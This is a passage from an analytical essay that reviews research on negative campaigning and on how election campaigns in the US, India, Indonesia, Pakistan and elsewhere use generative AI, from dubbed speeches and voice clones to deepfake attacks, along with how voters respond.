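Attacks lowered opinion of the target in 22 of 31 findings and opinion of the attacker in 33 of 40. After adjustments for sample size and measurement error, the average drop was 0.14 standard deviations for the target and 0.21 for the attacker. On a 100-point rating scale with a standard deviation of 25, that would be about 3.5 points for the target and 5 for the attacker. The two averages don't necessarily come from the same studies, so the difference between them is less certain than it appears. Only ten studies measured the net effect on opinion of the two candidates, and their results tended to go against the attacker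 but varied too much to be conclusive. Across 43 findings on voting, the average effect of attacking was about zero.

The studies compared negative campaigns with positive, neutral or less negative ones, so an effect of zero means that attacking did about as well as the alternative, not that it had no effect. In terms of the rule, *d* − *b* is roughly equal to *p* when everyone knows who the attacker is. If that is right, the average campaign should be nearly indifferent between attacking and promoting itself, and a fairly small drop in the chance of exposure could tip it towards attacking. With *d* = 5, *p* = 2 and *b* = 3, for instance, attacking and promoting are level at *q* = 1, but attacking is 1.5 points ahead at *q* = 1/2. This assumes that an attack from an unknown source does as much damage as a signed one, which may well be false.

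The average also hides differences between kinds of attack. Duggan, Milazzo and colleagues (2025), in *Personal attacks or policy debates?*, tested this with leaflets, the most common form of campaign contact in British general elections. In June 2022 the polling company YouGov showed 1,664 people a pair of leaflets from an invented contest between a sitting MP and a challenger, one Labour and one Conservative. The MP's leaflet was always neutral. The challenger's leaflet always contained some self-praise, and some versions also attacked the MP's policies, the MP personally, or both.

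The personal attacks were mild by American standards. They were modeled on real British leaflets that portray opponents as out-of-touch elites, with lines about expensive schools or a lack of local ties. People still rated the leaflet with the personal attack 1.7 points more negative on an 11-point scale than the one with no attack. They also liked the challenger less, but liked the MP no less and perhaps slightly more. The attack on policy alone had little effect on anyone's popularity.

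In this experiment, campaigners who also praised themselves in the same leaflet did not soften the backlash. It was strongest among people who supported no party or a party other than the two in the contest. This matters for *b*, because the attacker's committed supporters tolerate attacks much more than the voters a campaign is usually trying to win over. The experiment also suggests that the AI ads described above, which mostly ridicule the opponent as a person, are the riskier kind of attack, although their viewers were American and used to harsher material.

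### When voters have a third option

In a two-way race, a voter who dislikes both the attacker and the target has to pick one of them or stay at home, but in a three-way race that voter can choose the third candidate. Galasso, Nannicini and Nunnari tested this in *Positive Spillovers from Negative Campaigning*, using the 2015 race for mayor of Cava de' Tirreni, a town of about 55,000 people in southern Italy.

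Armando Lamberti, one of the two main challengers to the incumbent mayor, let researchers randomise his door-to-door campaign. Twenty volunteers knocked on doors and left leaflets for three weeks. In 18 of the town's 55 precincts they promoted Lamberti's plans, promising "more dialogue with the citizens". In another 18 they criticised the mayor over waste, taxes and debt. They did not visit the remaining 19.

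The other main challenger, who was not involved in either message, did about 3.7 percentage points better in the precincts with the negative message than in those with the positive one, a gain of about 13% on his average of around 29%. The incumbent and Lamberti both did slightly worse, but neither change was statistically significant.

The experiment is unusually realistic, but there are reasons to be careful with its results. The estimated losses for the incumbent and Lamberti total only about 1.2 points, a third of what the other challenger gained. The rest would have to come from smaller candidates, who were not part of the exchange, or from chance, which is quite possible with 36 precincts. The attack was also gentle. In a post-election survey, 35% of voters in the negative precincts thought Lamberti's campaign had been negative, against 23% in the positive ones. Lamberti finished a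 distant third, so some voters whom his message turned against the incumbent may have backed the challenger with a better chance of winning. The incumbent also turned out to be the weaker of Lamberti's two main rivals, and no candidate attacks the weaker rival in Skaperdas and Grofman's model.

Galasso and colleagues then ran a survey experiment to rule out tactical voting and party loyalty as explanations. They asked 2,971 Italians to imagine voting for mayor of the fictional town of Castelgufo. Actors played the candidates, who had similar backgrounds and no national party. The researchers told participants that the candidates had similar chances of winning. The incumbent always promoted himself, and so did the third candidate when there was one. The challenger promoted himself, attacked the incumbent calmly, or made the same attack while shouting and pounding the table.

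| Challenger's video | Two-way: challenger | Two-way: incumbent | Three-way: challenger | Three-way: incumbent | Three-way: third candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes himself | 54% | 46% | 29.4% | 34.7% | 35.9% |
| Attacks calmly | 46% | 54% | 17% | 30% | 53% |
| Attacks aggressively | 32.5% | 67.5% | 14.9% | 30.7% | 54.4% |

In the two-way race, the challenger's share was 8 points lower when he attacked calmly than when he promoted himself. In the three-way race, it was about 12 points lower, and nearly all the benefit went to the third candidate, while the incumbent's share did not change significantly. People who saw an attack also thought the challenger would make a worse mayor and was more extreme.

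These numbers are probably too large to apply to real campaigns. Respondents knew the challenger only from a single video, had no party loyalty that might lead them to excuse the attack, and could not abstain. Lau and colleagues found that studies with invented candidates tended to report bigger effects than studies with real ones, at least before adjusting for sample size. The direction is more believable than the size because it agrees with the field experiment and with the idea that an idle rival gains part of *d*.

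Irish voters have even more choice. They rank candidates in districts that elect three to five members, so they lose very little by moving a party down the list. In *Going negative when spoiled for choice?*, Duggan, Crepaz and Kneafsey (2024) used real Facebook videos in which two of the main parties, Sinn Féin and Fine Gael, attacked each other over housing or political integrity. They showed slightly edited versions to about 1,600 people who had intended to vote for one of the two parties at the previous general election. The attacks weakened the target's support among its own voters, which the Italian attacks had mostly failed to do. But the attacker also lost some of its own voters, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

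The sample left out undecided voters and supporters of other parties, so it is good for measuring damage and backlash among each side's own voters but poor for showing whether attacks win new voters.

If a third option makes attacks less rewarding, multi-candidate races should be less negative, and some evidence suggests they are. Galasso and colleagues cite Gandhi, Iorio and Urban, who found that American primaries below the presidential level had fewer negative ads when more candidates were running. Parties that may have to govern together have a further reason to limit their attacks. But the Irish paper also cites Valli and Nai (2022), who found no difference in how often candidates go negative in systems like Ireland's, so a weaker incentive to attack doesn't always lead to fewer attacks.

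Voting rules can also reverse the incentive. In Brazil, towns with more than 200,000 registered voters hold a runoff if nobody wins a majority, and smaller towns elect the leading candidate in a single round. Nakaguma and Souza compared towns on either side of that threshold and found that third-placed candidates attacked significantly more under the runoff system, often targeting the candidate in second place, because finishing second is enough to stay in the race. *Going Negative in Comparative Perspective*, which uses political ads from Brazil, Colombia and Mexico, also concludes that the electoral system and the level of competition together shape campaign strategy. In the United States, attacking is a poor choice in a crowded primary but a much better one in the runoff that follows, which has only two candidates. The Alabama ad with the AI raccoon came from a runoff.

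### Incumbents, women and whoever starts it

Candidates are more likely to go negative when they are behind in the polls, have less money than their rivals, face an incumbent or are in a close race, according to the research that Galasso and colleagues review. British MPs running for re-election are less likely than their challengers to send negative leaflets. These findings fit Skaperdas and Grofman's account, since incumbents are often ahead.

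It is less clear that attacks work better for challengers. Bratcher (2001), one of the studies in the meta-analysis, found that negative campaigning helped challengers and hurt incumbents in US Senate races from 1986 to 1998. But Lau and colleagues, to their surprise, found no such difference across the literature as a whole. The two results may be compatible, because if challengers keep adding attacks until the next one earns no more than promotion would, their extra attacks in real campaigns will look no more effective than other candidates' attacks. That argument does not apply to experiments, where researchers decide who attacks.

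Attacking appears to hurt female candidates more than male ones. Herrnson, Lay and Stokes (2003), cited by Galasso and colleagues, found that women were more likely to face backlash for going negative. A later study by Nai and colleagues, cited in the British leaflet paper, found that voters punish women for it especially in countries with low gender equality in government. The Italian survey and the Irish experiment offer little evidence on this, since the Italian candidates were all men and the Irish videos came from parties. In the rule, doubling *b* from 3 to 6 lowers the highest acceptable chance of exposure from 2/3 to 1/3. So a woman who wants to attack has more reason than a man in the same position to avoid doing it openly, or to leave it to somebody else.

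Backlash is more likely when a candidate attacks first than when the candidate answers an attack, but retaliating can still hurt the candidate. When Freedman, Wood and Lawton (1999) presented Virginia voters with hypothetical contests, candidates who hit back did slightly worse than those who stayed positive.

Whether attacking helps or hurts a candidate can depend on the type of election. Ansolabehere and Iyengar (1995) inserted real candidates' ads into local news programmes and showed them to about 2,200 residents of Southern California. Negative ads slightly lowered intended votes for the attacker in primaries and slightly raised them in general elections. In a general election, many voters already dislike the other party and the attacker usually has only one serious rival, while in a primary many of the voters like the candidate being criticised.

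### Why campaigns attack anyway

Campaigns attack less than people think, so there is less attacking to explain if attacks do no better than promotion on average. According to Lau and colleagues, careful counts put attacks at 30% to 40% of all campaign messages, so in most cases consultants are not recommending them. Attack ads seem more common than they are because they are somewhat easier to remember.

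Campaigns may also attack because they see the benefits more clearly than the costs. Lau and colleagues quote a former New Mexico legislator who said that you can watch your opponent's favourable ratings fall while the ad runs. The research suggests he was right that attacks lower the opponent's ratings. The attacker's own ratings may fall too, but that fall has many other possible causes, and nobody on the campaign has much reason to blame the ad.

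Lau and colleagues also suggest that consultants overrate attacks because they spend most of their creative effort on them. Most campaigns settle on one or two positive themes, then try out many different attacks with small groups of voters. When their side wins, consultants give the attacks too much of the credit. If this is right, generative AI could strengthen the habit, because it makes trying another attack cheaper.

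Famous success stories are also a poor guide to whether attacks work. The political scientist John Geer has shown that George H. W. Bush overtook Michael Dukakis in the 1988 presidential polls before beginning the attacks that many people credit for his comeback victory. Few people cite the failure of a 2005 ad by the consultants who had made the "Swift Boat" ads against John Kerry a year earlier. In the 2005 ad, the ex-wife of the Democratic candidate for governor of New Jersey criticised him. It backfired and helped turn a close race into an easy win for the Democrat.

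The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim, made by some researchers, that campaigns are making a mistake when they attack. Polarization Research Lab's *What the research shows* reviews the literature up to the early 2020s and reaches a "firm conclusion" that negative campaigning doesn't work as intended. But Lau and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that attacks hurt the attacker more than the target, and an average effect of zero is compatible with attacks that help in some races and backfire in others. A trailing candidate in a two-way general election, with money left over after making their name known, is in about the best position to attack, while the averages also include front-runners, crowded primaries and personal insults.

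The average also treats the attacker and the beneficiary as the same person, but in American politics they often aren't. The lab reports that 69% of the $2.1 billion spent on advertising in the 2022 midterms went to attacks. According to the title of its source, this figure is for outside spending, which would help explain why it is so much higher than the 30% to 40% for all messages. Galasso and colleagues cite research showing that attacks by outside groups cause less backlash than a candidate's own. If *b* and *L* were zero, attacking would be the better choice whenever *d* was larger than *p*, even if everyone knew who had paid for the ad.

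## What campaigns gain by presenting themselves with AI

Generative AI can also raise *p*, the gain from self-promotion. In the invented example above, an attack gains 4 points but loses 3 if people trace it to the campaign. If the gain from promotion rose from 2 points to 3, the highest chance of exposure at which an attack is still worth choosing over promotion would fall from 2/3 to 1/3. AI is most likely to raise *p* when it helps a candidate reach voters who would otherwise have heard nothing from the campaign. The best-documented attempts come from India, Indonesia and Pakistan, where campaigns used AI more heavily than elsewhere in 2024 and mostly without trying to deceive anyone, according to the Munich Security Conference (2024).

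### Dubbed speeches

In December 2023 Narendra Modi addressed an audience in Varanasi in Hindi while Bhashini, an AI tool, translated his speech into Tamil in real time. Through social media, the Tamil version then reached thousands of people who had never heard him in their own language, according to The Diplomat's *AI and India's General Elections* (2024). NDTV's *PM Modi's Speeches In 8 Languages, Dubbed By AI* describes how his AI-dubbed speeches later appeared on separate X accounts for Bangla, Kannada, Tamil, Telugu, Punjabi, Marathi, Odia and Malayalam.

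Parties could always hire interpreters and voice actors, but presumably not to dub every speech into eight languages. Modi was already well known after nearly ten years as prime minister, but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada suggests that dubbing may help his Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) in the south and east, because many Indians regard it as a party of Hindi speakers. A little-known candidate in a multilingual district might gain more, because a dubbed speech could be the first thing many voters hear from the candidate.

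Modi consented, and he told the Varanasi audience what he was doing. He also had help that a challenger would lack, because Bhashini is a government project and reportedly comes pre-installed in an app that the BJP runs, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dispatches on Tech and Democracy*.

Dubbing causes more trouble when listeners may think that the politician really speaks the language. Eric Adams, then mayor of New York, caused an outcry in October 2023 when he revealed that he used AI to speak Mandarin. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) cites a headline that includes the complaint that he was "making deep fakes of himself". His critics objected even though he had obviously agreed to the use of his own voice.

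### Greetings and calls in a cloned voice

Candidates don't have time to record a message for each voter, so Indian campaign teams used voice clones. Some commissioned religious greetings in the candidate's voice, according to interviews by Daepp and colleagues. In November 2023, a startup called The Indian Deepfaker cloned the voice of a state leader of the opposition Congress party and sent personalised audio messages to potential voters, according to *Deepfakes Dominate as India's Election Season Unfolds*. Campaign workers in the small state of Sikkim also used the technique, going door to door and asking people to scan a QR code to hear a message, according to New Lines Magazine's *AI and Deepfakes Played a Big Role in India's Elections*.

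Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who makes synthetic media for Indian campaigns, told Karen Rebelo that cloning ten people's voices costs less than five dollars.

It is harder to say how many people all this reached. Schneier on Security's *Indian Election Was Awash in Deepfakes* mentions estimates that millions of Indian voters saw deepfakes, but that figure includes deepfakes of dead politicians and celebrities as well as candidates' greetings. A review of 1,536 news articles from the first half of 2024, published by the German foreign policy institute DGAP, found 62 cases of AI use in India. It lists personalised WhatsApp messages among the main trends, but the number of cases doesn't measure reach, because one case can be a single video or a message to a whole state.

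Campaigns can also reach people without persuading them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet* cites emerging evidence that AI-driven microtargeting, which tailors messages to small groups or individuals, has limited effects. A greeting by name is simpler than a tailored argument. It might please people who know a machine made it, or they might just as easily see it as spam.

Automated contact has its own risk, because nobody checks each message before a voter receives it. Prabowo Subianto's campaign in Indonesia launched a chatbot in December 2023 and withdrew it shortly afterwards. The bot had told users that the state ideology has seven pillars instead of five.

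### Cartoons and heroes

Prabowo had lost two presidential elections as a fiery nationalist. For his third, in February 2024, his campaign gave him a cuddly image. Reuters' *How Generative AI is transforming Indonesia's election* (2024) describes a chubby-cheeked cartoon of him, made with the image generator Midjourney, that cradles his cat and makes Korean-style finger hearts. The campaign put it on billboards, sweatshirts and stickers.

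An illustrator could have drawn that cartoon, but AI made it cheap to produce many variations and allowed supporters to take part. The campaign's app let them place themselves in AI-made scenes, such as a jungle trek beside the candidate, and share them. TikTok posts with the tag #Prabowo had about 19 billion views by early February, or more than 90 for each of Indonesia's 205 million voters. That total covers every post with the tag, including any that criticised him or used no AI.

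A 19-year-old shopkeeper told Reuters that she would vote for Prabowo mainly because he was "gemoy", slang for cute. Her account fits the January polls, in which he had more than 60% of voters from Generation Z, the youngest group, and 42% of millennials. But he also led by about 20 points overall, had the implicit support of a popular president, and was running with that president's 36-year-old son. Inside Indonesia's *The great rebrand* reports that his makeover relied on ordinary caricatures and choreographed dance moves as well as AI images. Prabowo's win is good evidence that a soft image didn't hurt him, but it can't show how many votes his use of AI gained him.

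Less famous candidates bought similar help in the form of text. Yose Rizal, an Indonesian consultant, said he had sold his app Pemilu.AI to 700 legislative candidates, a figure Reuters could not confirm. Candidates told the app how they wanted to come across, and it wrote speeches and slogans to match. The traits they asked for most were "humble" and "religious".

In Argentina in 2023, one presidential candidate's staff chose a tougher image for him, showing him as a soldier in battle and borrowing the style of Soviet propaganda. Marchal and colleagues count this among undisclosed uses of AI, though a poster in that style is probably fairly hard to mistake for a photograph.

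### A voice for a jailed candidate

AI let Imran Khan's party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), campaign with his voice while he was in jail, which money could not have bought. Khan had been held since August 2023, the authorities had banned the party's rallies, and state censors kept him off radio and television. In December the party closed a five-hour online rally with a speech in his cloned voice. DW reported that more than 4.5 million people viewed it across Facebook, X and YouTube, even though social media had been restricted for seven hours that night.

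Jibran Ilyas, social media chief of Imran Khan's party, called the decision to use an AI clone of Khan's voice "a no-brainer" now that Khan could no longer appear at rallies, according to IBTimes UK's *Imran Khan Deploys AI Clone To Campaign From Behind Bars In Pakistan*. A caption periodically identified the voice as AI-generated, and the message opened and closed with real clips from old speeches.

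Khan clearly consented to the speech in general, but it is less clear that he approved its exact wording. According to PTI, he sent out a shorthand script, which others expanded into his rhetorical style before software turned it into audio. A party official gave a simpler account in Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023), saying that Khan sent a written message and the party turned it into speech with a cloned voice. Politicians often read out words that someone else wrote, but they can usually remove lines first, and it is not clear that Khan could.

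Candidates backed by Khan's party won more seats than any rival in February 2024, and the AI victory speech followed. Fortune (2024) describes a wave of popular support for Khan, so the result can't be credited to the voice clone. The clone's main effect was probably to give him a presence in a campaign the state was trying to exclude him from. A written message would have carried the same words, but the party evidently thought his voice would be more effective.

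AI can also let a campaign feature a politician who is ill. In West Bengal, a communist party released an AI video in which Buddhadeb Bhattacharjee, an 80-year-old former chief minister too ill to appear in public, urged people to "save the country and the state".

### Reviving dead leaders

M. Karunanidhi led the Dravida Munnetra Kazhagam (DMK), the ruling party of Tamil Nadu, until his death in 2018. In early 2024 an AI version of him gave an eight-minute speech at a book launch, its third such appearance in six months, according to an Al Jazeera report that the AI Incident Database reproduces. The speech praised the leadership of his son, M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister.

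Senthil Nayagam, whose firm Muonium made the video, said that a visual effects artist would once have needed three days to make it. He also compared it with the cost of a rally, saying in The Star's *Ghost in the machine* (2024) that "bringing crowds is a difficult thing" and that voters had grown used to laser and drone shows. A DMK spokesman said in The Nation Thailand's *Deepfake videos and images grow ahead of Indian polls, stirring unease* that the party wanted to use the novelty to draw crowds.

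Parties in Tamil Nadu have kept buying AI campaign content even though its novelty fades. South First's *Election, AI strategists and borrowed charisma* describes Muonium making AI films for another party about the history of the Vanniyar community, and quotes the founder of one AI firm: "We are weaponising nostalgia."

The largest documented audience for an AI recreation of a dead politician was in Indonesia. Golkar, a party backing Prabowo, released a three-minute video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, urged people to vote. Chen reported for CNN that it had more than 4.7 million views on X alone. Golkar labelled the clips as AI and called them "positive messages".

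Nearly every viewer knows that the speaker is dead, so these videos deceive few people about their source. They can still mislead people about what the dead person would have thought. Stalin could perhaps speak for his father's wishes, but the speech praised Stalin himself. The DMK's main rival released a clip in which the voice of its late leader, J. Jayalalithaa, asked people to stand with the party's current head, an endorsement she had never given. Marchal and colleagues found the same technique outside elections, for example when two activist groups cloned the voices of school shooting victims to press the US Congress on gun laws. The researchers object that such uses exploit people who cannot consent.

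### Evidence that it wins votes

There is little experimental evidence on any of these uses. The most detailed study of a flattering fake, Muhtadi and Wihardja's *Deepfakes and Selective Belief* (2024), is a survey of 1,919 Indonesians, interviewed in November 2023, before the official campaign, and again between 2 and 9 February 2024, shortly before the vote on 14 February. In the second round, interviewers showed people two deepfakes. One showed a party chairman scolding Anies Baswedan, a rival of Prabowo, and the other showed Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic, which could appeal to Muslim voters.

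| Deepfake | Had seen or heard it before | Believed it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Anies takes a scolding | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic | 18.6% | 28.2% |

More people had come across the attack, a supposedly leaked telling-off, but more believed the flattering video of Prabowo speaking Arabic. That may be because a politician speaking Arabic is more plausible than a leaked telling-off, or because Prabowo already had more supporters. People who leaned towards his opponents before the campaign were less likely to believe the video, though the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Those who leaned towards Prabowo before the campaign were no more likely than others to believe it. When Muhtadi and Wihardja used voting intentions from the second interview, his supporters were more likely to believe it, but by then the video could have influenced their voting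 intentions as easily as their intentions influenced their belief. These results suggest that a flattering fake is least likely to convince the voters a candidate still needs to win, though the survey measured belief and not votes.

Researchers at Utah Valley University asked 632 people how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative and found that deepfakes persuaded them as well as real footage did, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. If the same is true of candidates, AI helps a campaign only with messages it could not have filmed, such as Khan's, or could not have afforded to film.

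The other experiment came from the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants. It used an ad in which a fictional mayoral candidate promotes himself and contrasts himself with his opponent. Respondents saw either a real version or one with the same script and an AI-made voice and face, with or without a notice that AI had "manipulated or generated" the ad. The notice caused mistrust, according to Campaigns and Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The researchers deliberately made the wording as vague as they could, so a notice saying that AI had translated the speech might cause less mistrust.

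### Why the risk is low

A campaign that promotes itself wants people to know who is speaking, so the risk of being identified, which strongly affects whether an attack is worthwhile, hardly matters. Candidates who have their own voices cloned also won't sue for defamation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* notes that much of the US state legislation on AI in elections applies only to content meant to harm a candidate.

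The Indian Deepfaker cloned candidates' voices and made younger-looking pictures of them for several parties, but it turned down more than 50 requests to alter video or audio of opponents, including some for pornography. The firm had the same tools for both jobs, so the cost of the technology can't explain the refusals. Fear of the law is a likelier reason. The refusals probably didn't prevent many attacks, however. Jadoun told Rebelo that parties don't go to companies for unethical work, because anyone can do it themselves.

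Campaigns can also admit to using AI without spoiling a flattering message. Ritwick Shrivastav, an Indian political consultant, told Daepp and colleagues that his team had deliberately made one candidate's picture more cartoonish so that viewers would know it was not real. People who followed the story did not care, he said: "The messaging that you wanted to deliver, you have delivered that." Satirical attacks can be open about using AI too, though they still risk backlash, but an attack that depends on viewers believing a fabricated scene is real cannot.

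Shrivastav is a practitioner and did not test his view. It also concerns disclosing AI use through visual style, which may work differently from a written notice. People find a cartoon amusing and can see that it is artificial, whereas a disclaimer reads like a warning.

### Where self-promotion misleads

These advantages depend on the person shown being the one who benefits, and on viewers understanding what they see. The candidates whom The Indian Deepfaker made look younger had agreed to their pictures, but voters who took them for photographs were misled about the candidates' ages. In Philadelphia, consultants working for the sheriff used AI to fabricate positive news stories for her campaign website. Marchal and colleagues describe such undisclosed image-building as an emerging but less common form of misuse. However, their cases come from press reports, which are unlikely to cover a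 slightly improved portrait. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no disclosure notices on the X posts they checked, which suggests that undisclosed use is more common than the reported scandals.

Invented endorsements don't have the protection of consent. The two Indian film actors shown in faked videos in April 2024 went to the police, but millions of people had already seen the clips, according to Digital Narratives' *Artificial Intelligence has a starring role in India's 18th General Elections*. One of them, Ranveer Singh, appeared to criticise Modi over unemployment and inflation before recommending the Congress party, Index on Censorship reports. The video was therefore an attack as well as an endorsement. Before a state election in late 2023, Congress itself circulated a video in which the leader of the rival BRS party told people to vote for Congress. BRS said the video was a deepfake.

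Such fakes don't always spread because of AI. *Slopaganda (2025)* argues that Trump's false Taylor Swift endorsement spread more because of the size of his audience than because of the technology.

Inventing supporters is safer for a campaign than faking celebrities, because no real person can object to being imitated. Prabowo's team acknowledged using AI characters in a campaign ad (The Jakarta Post, *Prabowo-Gibran team says AI characters used in campaign ad*, 2023). Viewers are still misled if they take the people in an ad for real supporters, as they would be by Crockett's enlarged crowd.

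The Munich Security Conference worries that as voters get used to AI-generated media that candidates have approved, malicious fakes will become harder to spot. Campaigns could reduce that danger by labelling their own material, but Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024) reports that New York University researchers found such labels hurt the candidates who use AI. A campaign with a harmless dubbed speech may therefore do better by not disclosing that it used AI.

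## How voters respond to attacks made with AI

With ordinary attacks, damage to the target and backlash against the attacker roughly cancel out on average. A video fabricated with AI might do more damage than a critical voice-over, which would raise *d*, the attacker's gain from the damage. But many voters dislike AI in politics whatever its purpose, so using it visibly could add to the backlash, *b*.

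### What people disapprove of

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) reports an April 2024 survey of 1,199 Americans about 15 ways campaigns use AI. The researchers sorted the uses into campaign operations (internal work such as transcription), voter outreach (finding voters and testing messages on them) and deception. Each respondent read short descriptions of three uses from each group and rated on seven-point scales how worrying each one was and whether it broke campaign norms. The table gives the share of answers above the midpoint for some of the 15 uses.

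| Use of AI | Group | Worrying | Breaks norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake grassroots support on social media | Deception | 76% | 70% |
| Deepfakes that attack an opponent | Deception | 72% | 68% |
| Deepfakes that promote the candidate | Deception | 72% | 69% |
| Optimising ads | Outreach | 64% | 58% |
| Data-driven targeting | Outreach | 56% | 56% |
| Automating interactions | Operations | 68% | 64% |
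| Harmless deepfakes | Operations | 56% | 57% |
| Transcription | Operations | 54% | 53% |
| Allocating resources | Operations | 50% | 48% |

Respondents disapproved of deceptive self-promotion just as much as deceptive attacks. They apparently objected to the deception rather than the hostility, so their disapproval gives a campaign no reason to prefer one to the other.

They were also wary of uses of AI that deceive nobody. More than half thought that using it for transcription broke campaign norms, and the share worried by a hostile deepfake was only about 15 percentage points higher than the share worried by a harmless one. News coverage may contribute to this. For the version of the study published in 2026, Jungherr and colleagues also analysed 3,333 news articles about AI in US elections. About 64% discussed deception, and fewer than 9% discussed operations or outreach.

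Disapproval was, if anything, stronger by the 2026 midterms, though the survey questions differ. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) cites a survey of 1,568 likely voters by the American Association of Political Consultants' foundation. Around nine in ten said it was "completely unacceptable" to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and disclosing the use of AI did not change that.

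### Whether the attacker loses support

Disapproval does a campaign little harm if it doesn't change how people rate the campaign or vote. Jungherr and colleagues tested whether it changes either in two experiments in June 2024, before Joe Biden left the presidential race.

In the first study, 1,985 people read about campaigns using AI for deception, operations or outreach, or read nothing. Those who read about deception were more worried than any other group and more likely to see a violation of norms. They did not rate the parties significantly lower or think elections less fair.

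The second experiment had 4,451 participants, split almost evenly between Democrats, Republicans and independents. Some read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, some read about deceptive uses by Republican candidates, and a control group read nothing. Democrats and Republicans both recognised deceptive uses by their own party as a breach of norms. But no group, including supporters of the other party, gave the party described as deceptive a significantly lower rating. Jungherr and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which ruled out an effect big enough to matter. This is better evidence for a negligible effect than an ordinary null result would be.

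The finding for independents is the most useful for a campaign. Partisans tend to excuse their own side, and the other side's supporters probably can't think much worse of a party they already dislike. Neither of these keeps independents from changing their opinion of a party. In the British leaflet experiment, people without a stake in the contest reacted most strongly against a personal attack.

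This result does not show that voters never penalise AI attacks. The experiment measured opinion of a whole party, and most Americans settled their view of the Democrats and Republicans long ago, so a paragraph about what some candidates did is unlikely to change that view much. Opinion of one candidate should change more easily, particularly if the candidate is not well known, and the British participants did like the challenger less after a single leaflet. Participants in the American experiment also read only a short description rather than watching a video. Jungherr and colleagues accept that this may understate the effect of repeated exposure, vivid footage and the news coverage that follows. In the published version they limit their conclusion about incentives to the polarised politics of the United States.

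The experiments mostly rule out a backlash against parties whose candidates deceive people with AI, but they leave open whether voters punish the particular candidate whose ad they have just seen.

Reading about AI deception did change opinion about AI. In the first experiment, 29% of the control group agreed that the development and use of powerful AI should stop immediately, compared with 38% of those who had read about deception. In the second, Democrats became more likely to support a ban whichever party they had read about. If voters do punish anybody for AI deception, it may be the technology's makers and every campaign that uses it, including the honest ones. A deceptive campaign would suffer only a small part of the harm from stricter rules, and it would suffer the same harm if only its opponents deceived, so the prospect of such rules is a weak reason for any one campaign to hold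 back.

### Damage from fakes that viewers recognise

Experiments on how attacks affect their targets usually show people a fabricated clip without saying who made it, so they measure the damage to the target but not any backlash against the attacker.

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, compared deepfake videos, including one of the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren, with the same kind of falsehood in audio and text. The researchers made the videos with a professional actor and industry partners. People found them about as credible as the audio and text. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the Warren video worsened opinion of her only slightly more than the audio and text did, and not significantly more than an ordinary attack ad. If that holds for today's better fakes,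 AI appeals to attackers because of its price and the freedom to invent scenes, since its effect on voters is much the same.

Credibility is also a poor predictor of harm. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,187 people in the United States and the Netherlands saw deepfakes of a prominent Democrat that ranged from plausible to absurd. Participants found the plausible fake much more credible, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician.

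Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues then tested how long such damage lasts and whether anything repairs it. They published the experiment in *Communication Research* in March 2026 as *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The fullest public description of it is Petrova (2026), *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*.

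The team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the two countries in 2021 and surveyed them three times within a week. Participants watched either a real political speech or a manipulated one. The American fake showed Nancy Pelosi sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch fake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme speech against immigrants. Some participants read general advice on spotting false news before watching, and others read a point-by-point fact-check afterwards.

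In both countries, people found the fakes far less believable than the genuine speeches but still thought worse of the politicians. Opinions fell most among people who had liked the politician beforehand, since those who disliked Pelosi or Buma already rated them low. People's wider political views did not change; for example, Americans who saw the Pelosi clip did not become more supportive of the Capitol riot.

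The low average rating for believability doesn't rule out a minority of viewers who were taken in, or who half wondered whether the clips were real, and that minority might account for much of the damage. The fact-checks count against this explanation, because they made people believe the clips even less but did nothing to restore opinion of the politicians. Fact-checks have worked better elsewhere, removing much or all of the damage from invented videos of sex, corruption and prejudice scandals. The advice on spotting false news had almost no effect on anything.

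Petrova also reports that the American participants who saw the clip twice thought even worse of Pelosi, though they found it no more believable the second time. In both countries, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week. A campaign would therefore want to show a fake like this often and close to the vote, or it would have to keep paying for new ones.

These fakes had visible glitches and used voice actors, so current tools would produce something harder to spot. They also showed the politician expressing the opposite of their known views. Most of the American ads of 2026 instead exaggerated views that the opponent's critics already complained about. A fake Talarico singing about gender transition doesn't show him changing sides, so a Democrat who sees it may just be annoyed with the people who made it. No experiment described here tests that kind of caricature on the target's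 own supporters.

The effect of a deepfake may also depend on who sees it. *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes* reports an early experiment with 278 people. Among those the clip was tailored to, opinions of both the politician and his party fell. But this group was much smaller than the researchers had expected, so the result is fragile. The finding may become more relevant as targeting improves. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help direct future ads to very specific audiences.

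The main lesson for the choice between attacking and promoting is that *d* does not depend on fooling anyone. If it did, openly artificial attacks such as Paxton's video of Cornyn dancing would be hard to explain, except as jokes for people who already agree. A campaign also has less need to hide if it can do some damage openly.

### What an AI notice does to the attack and to the attacker

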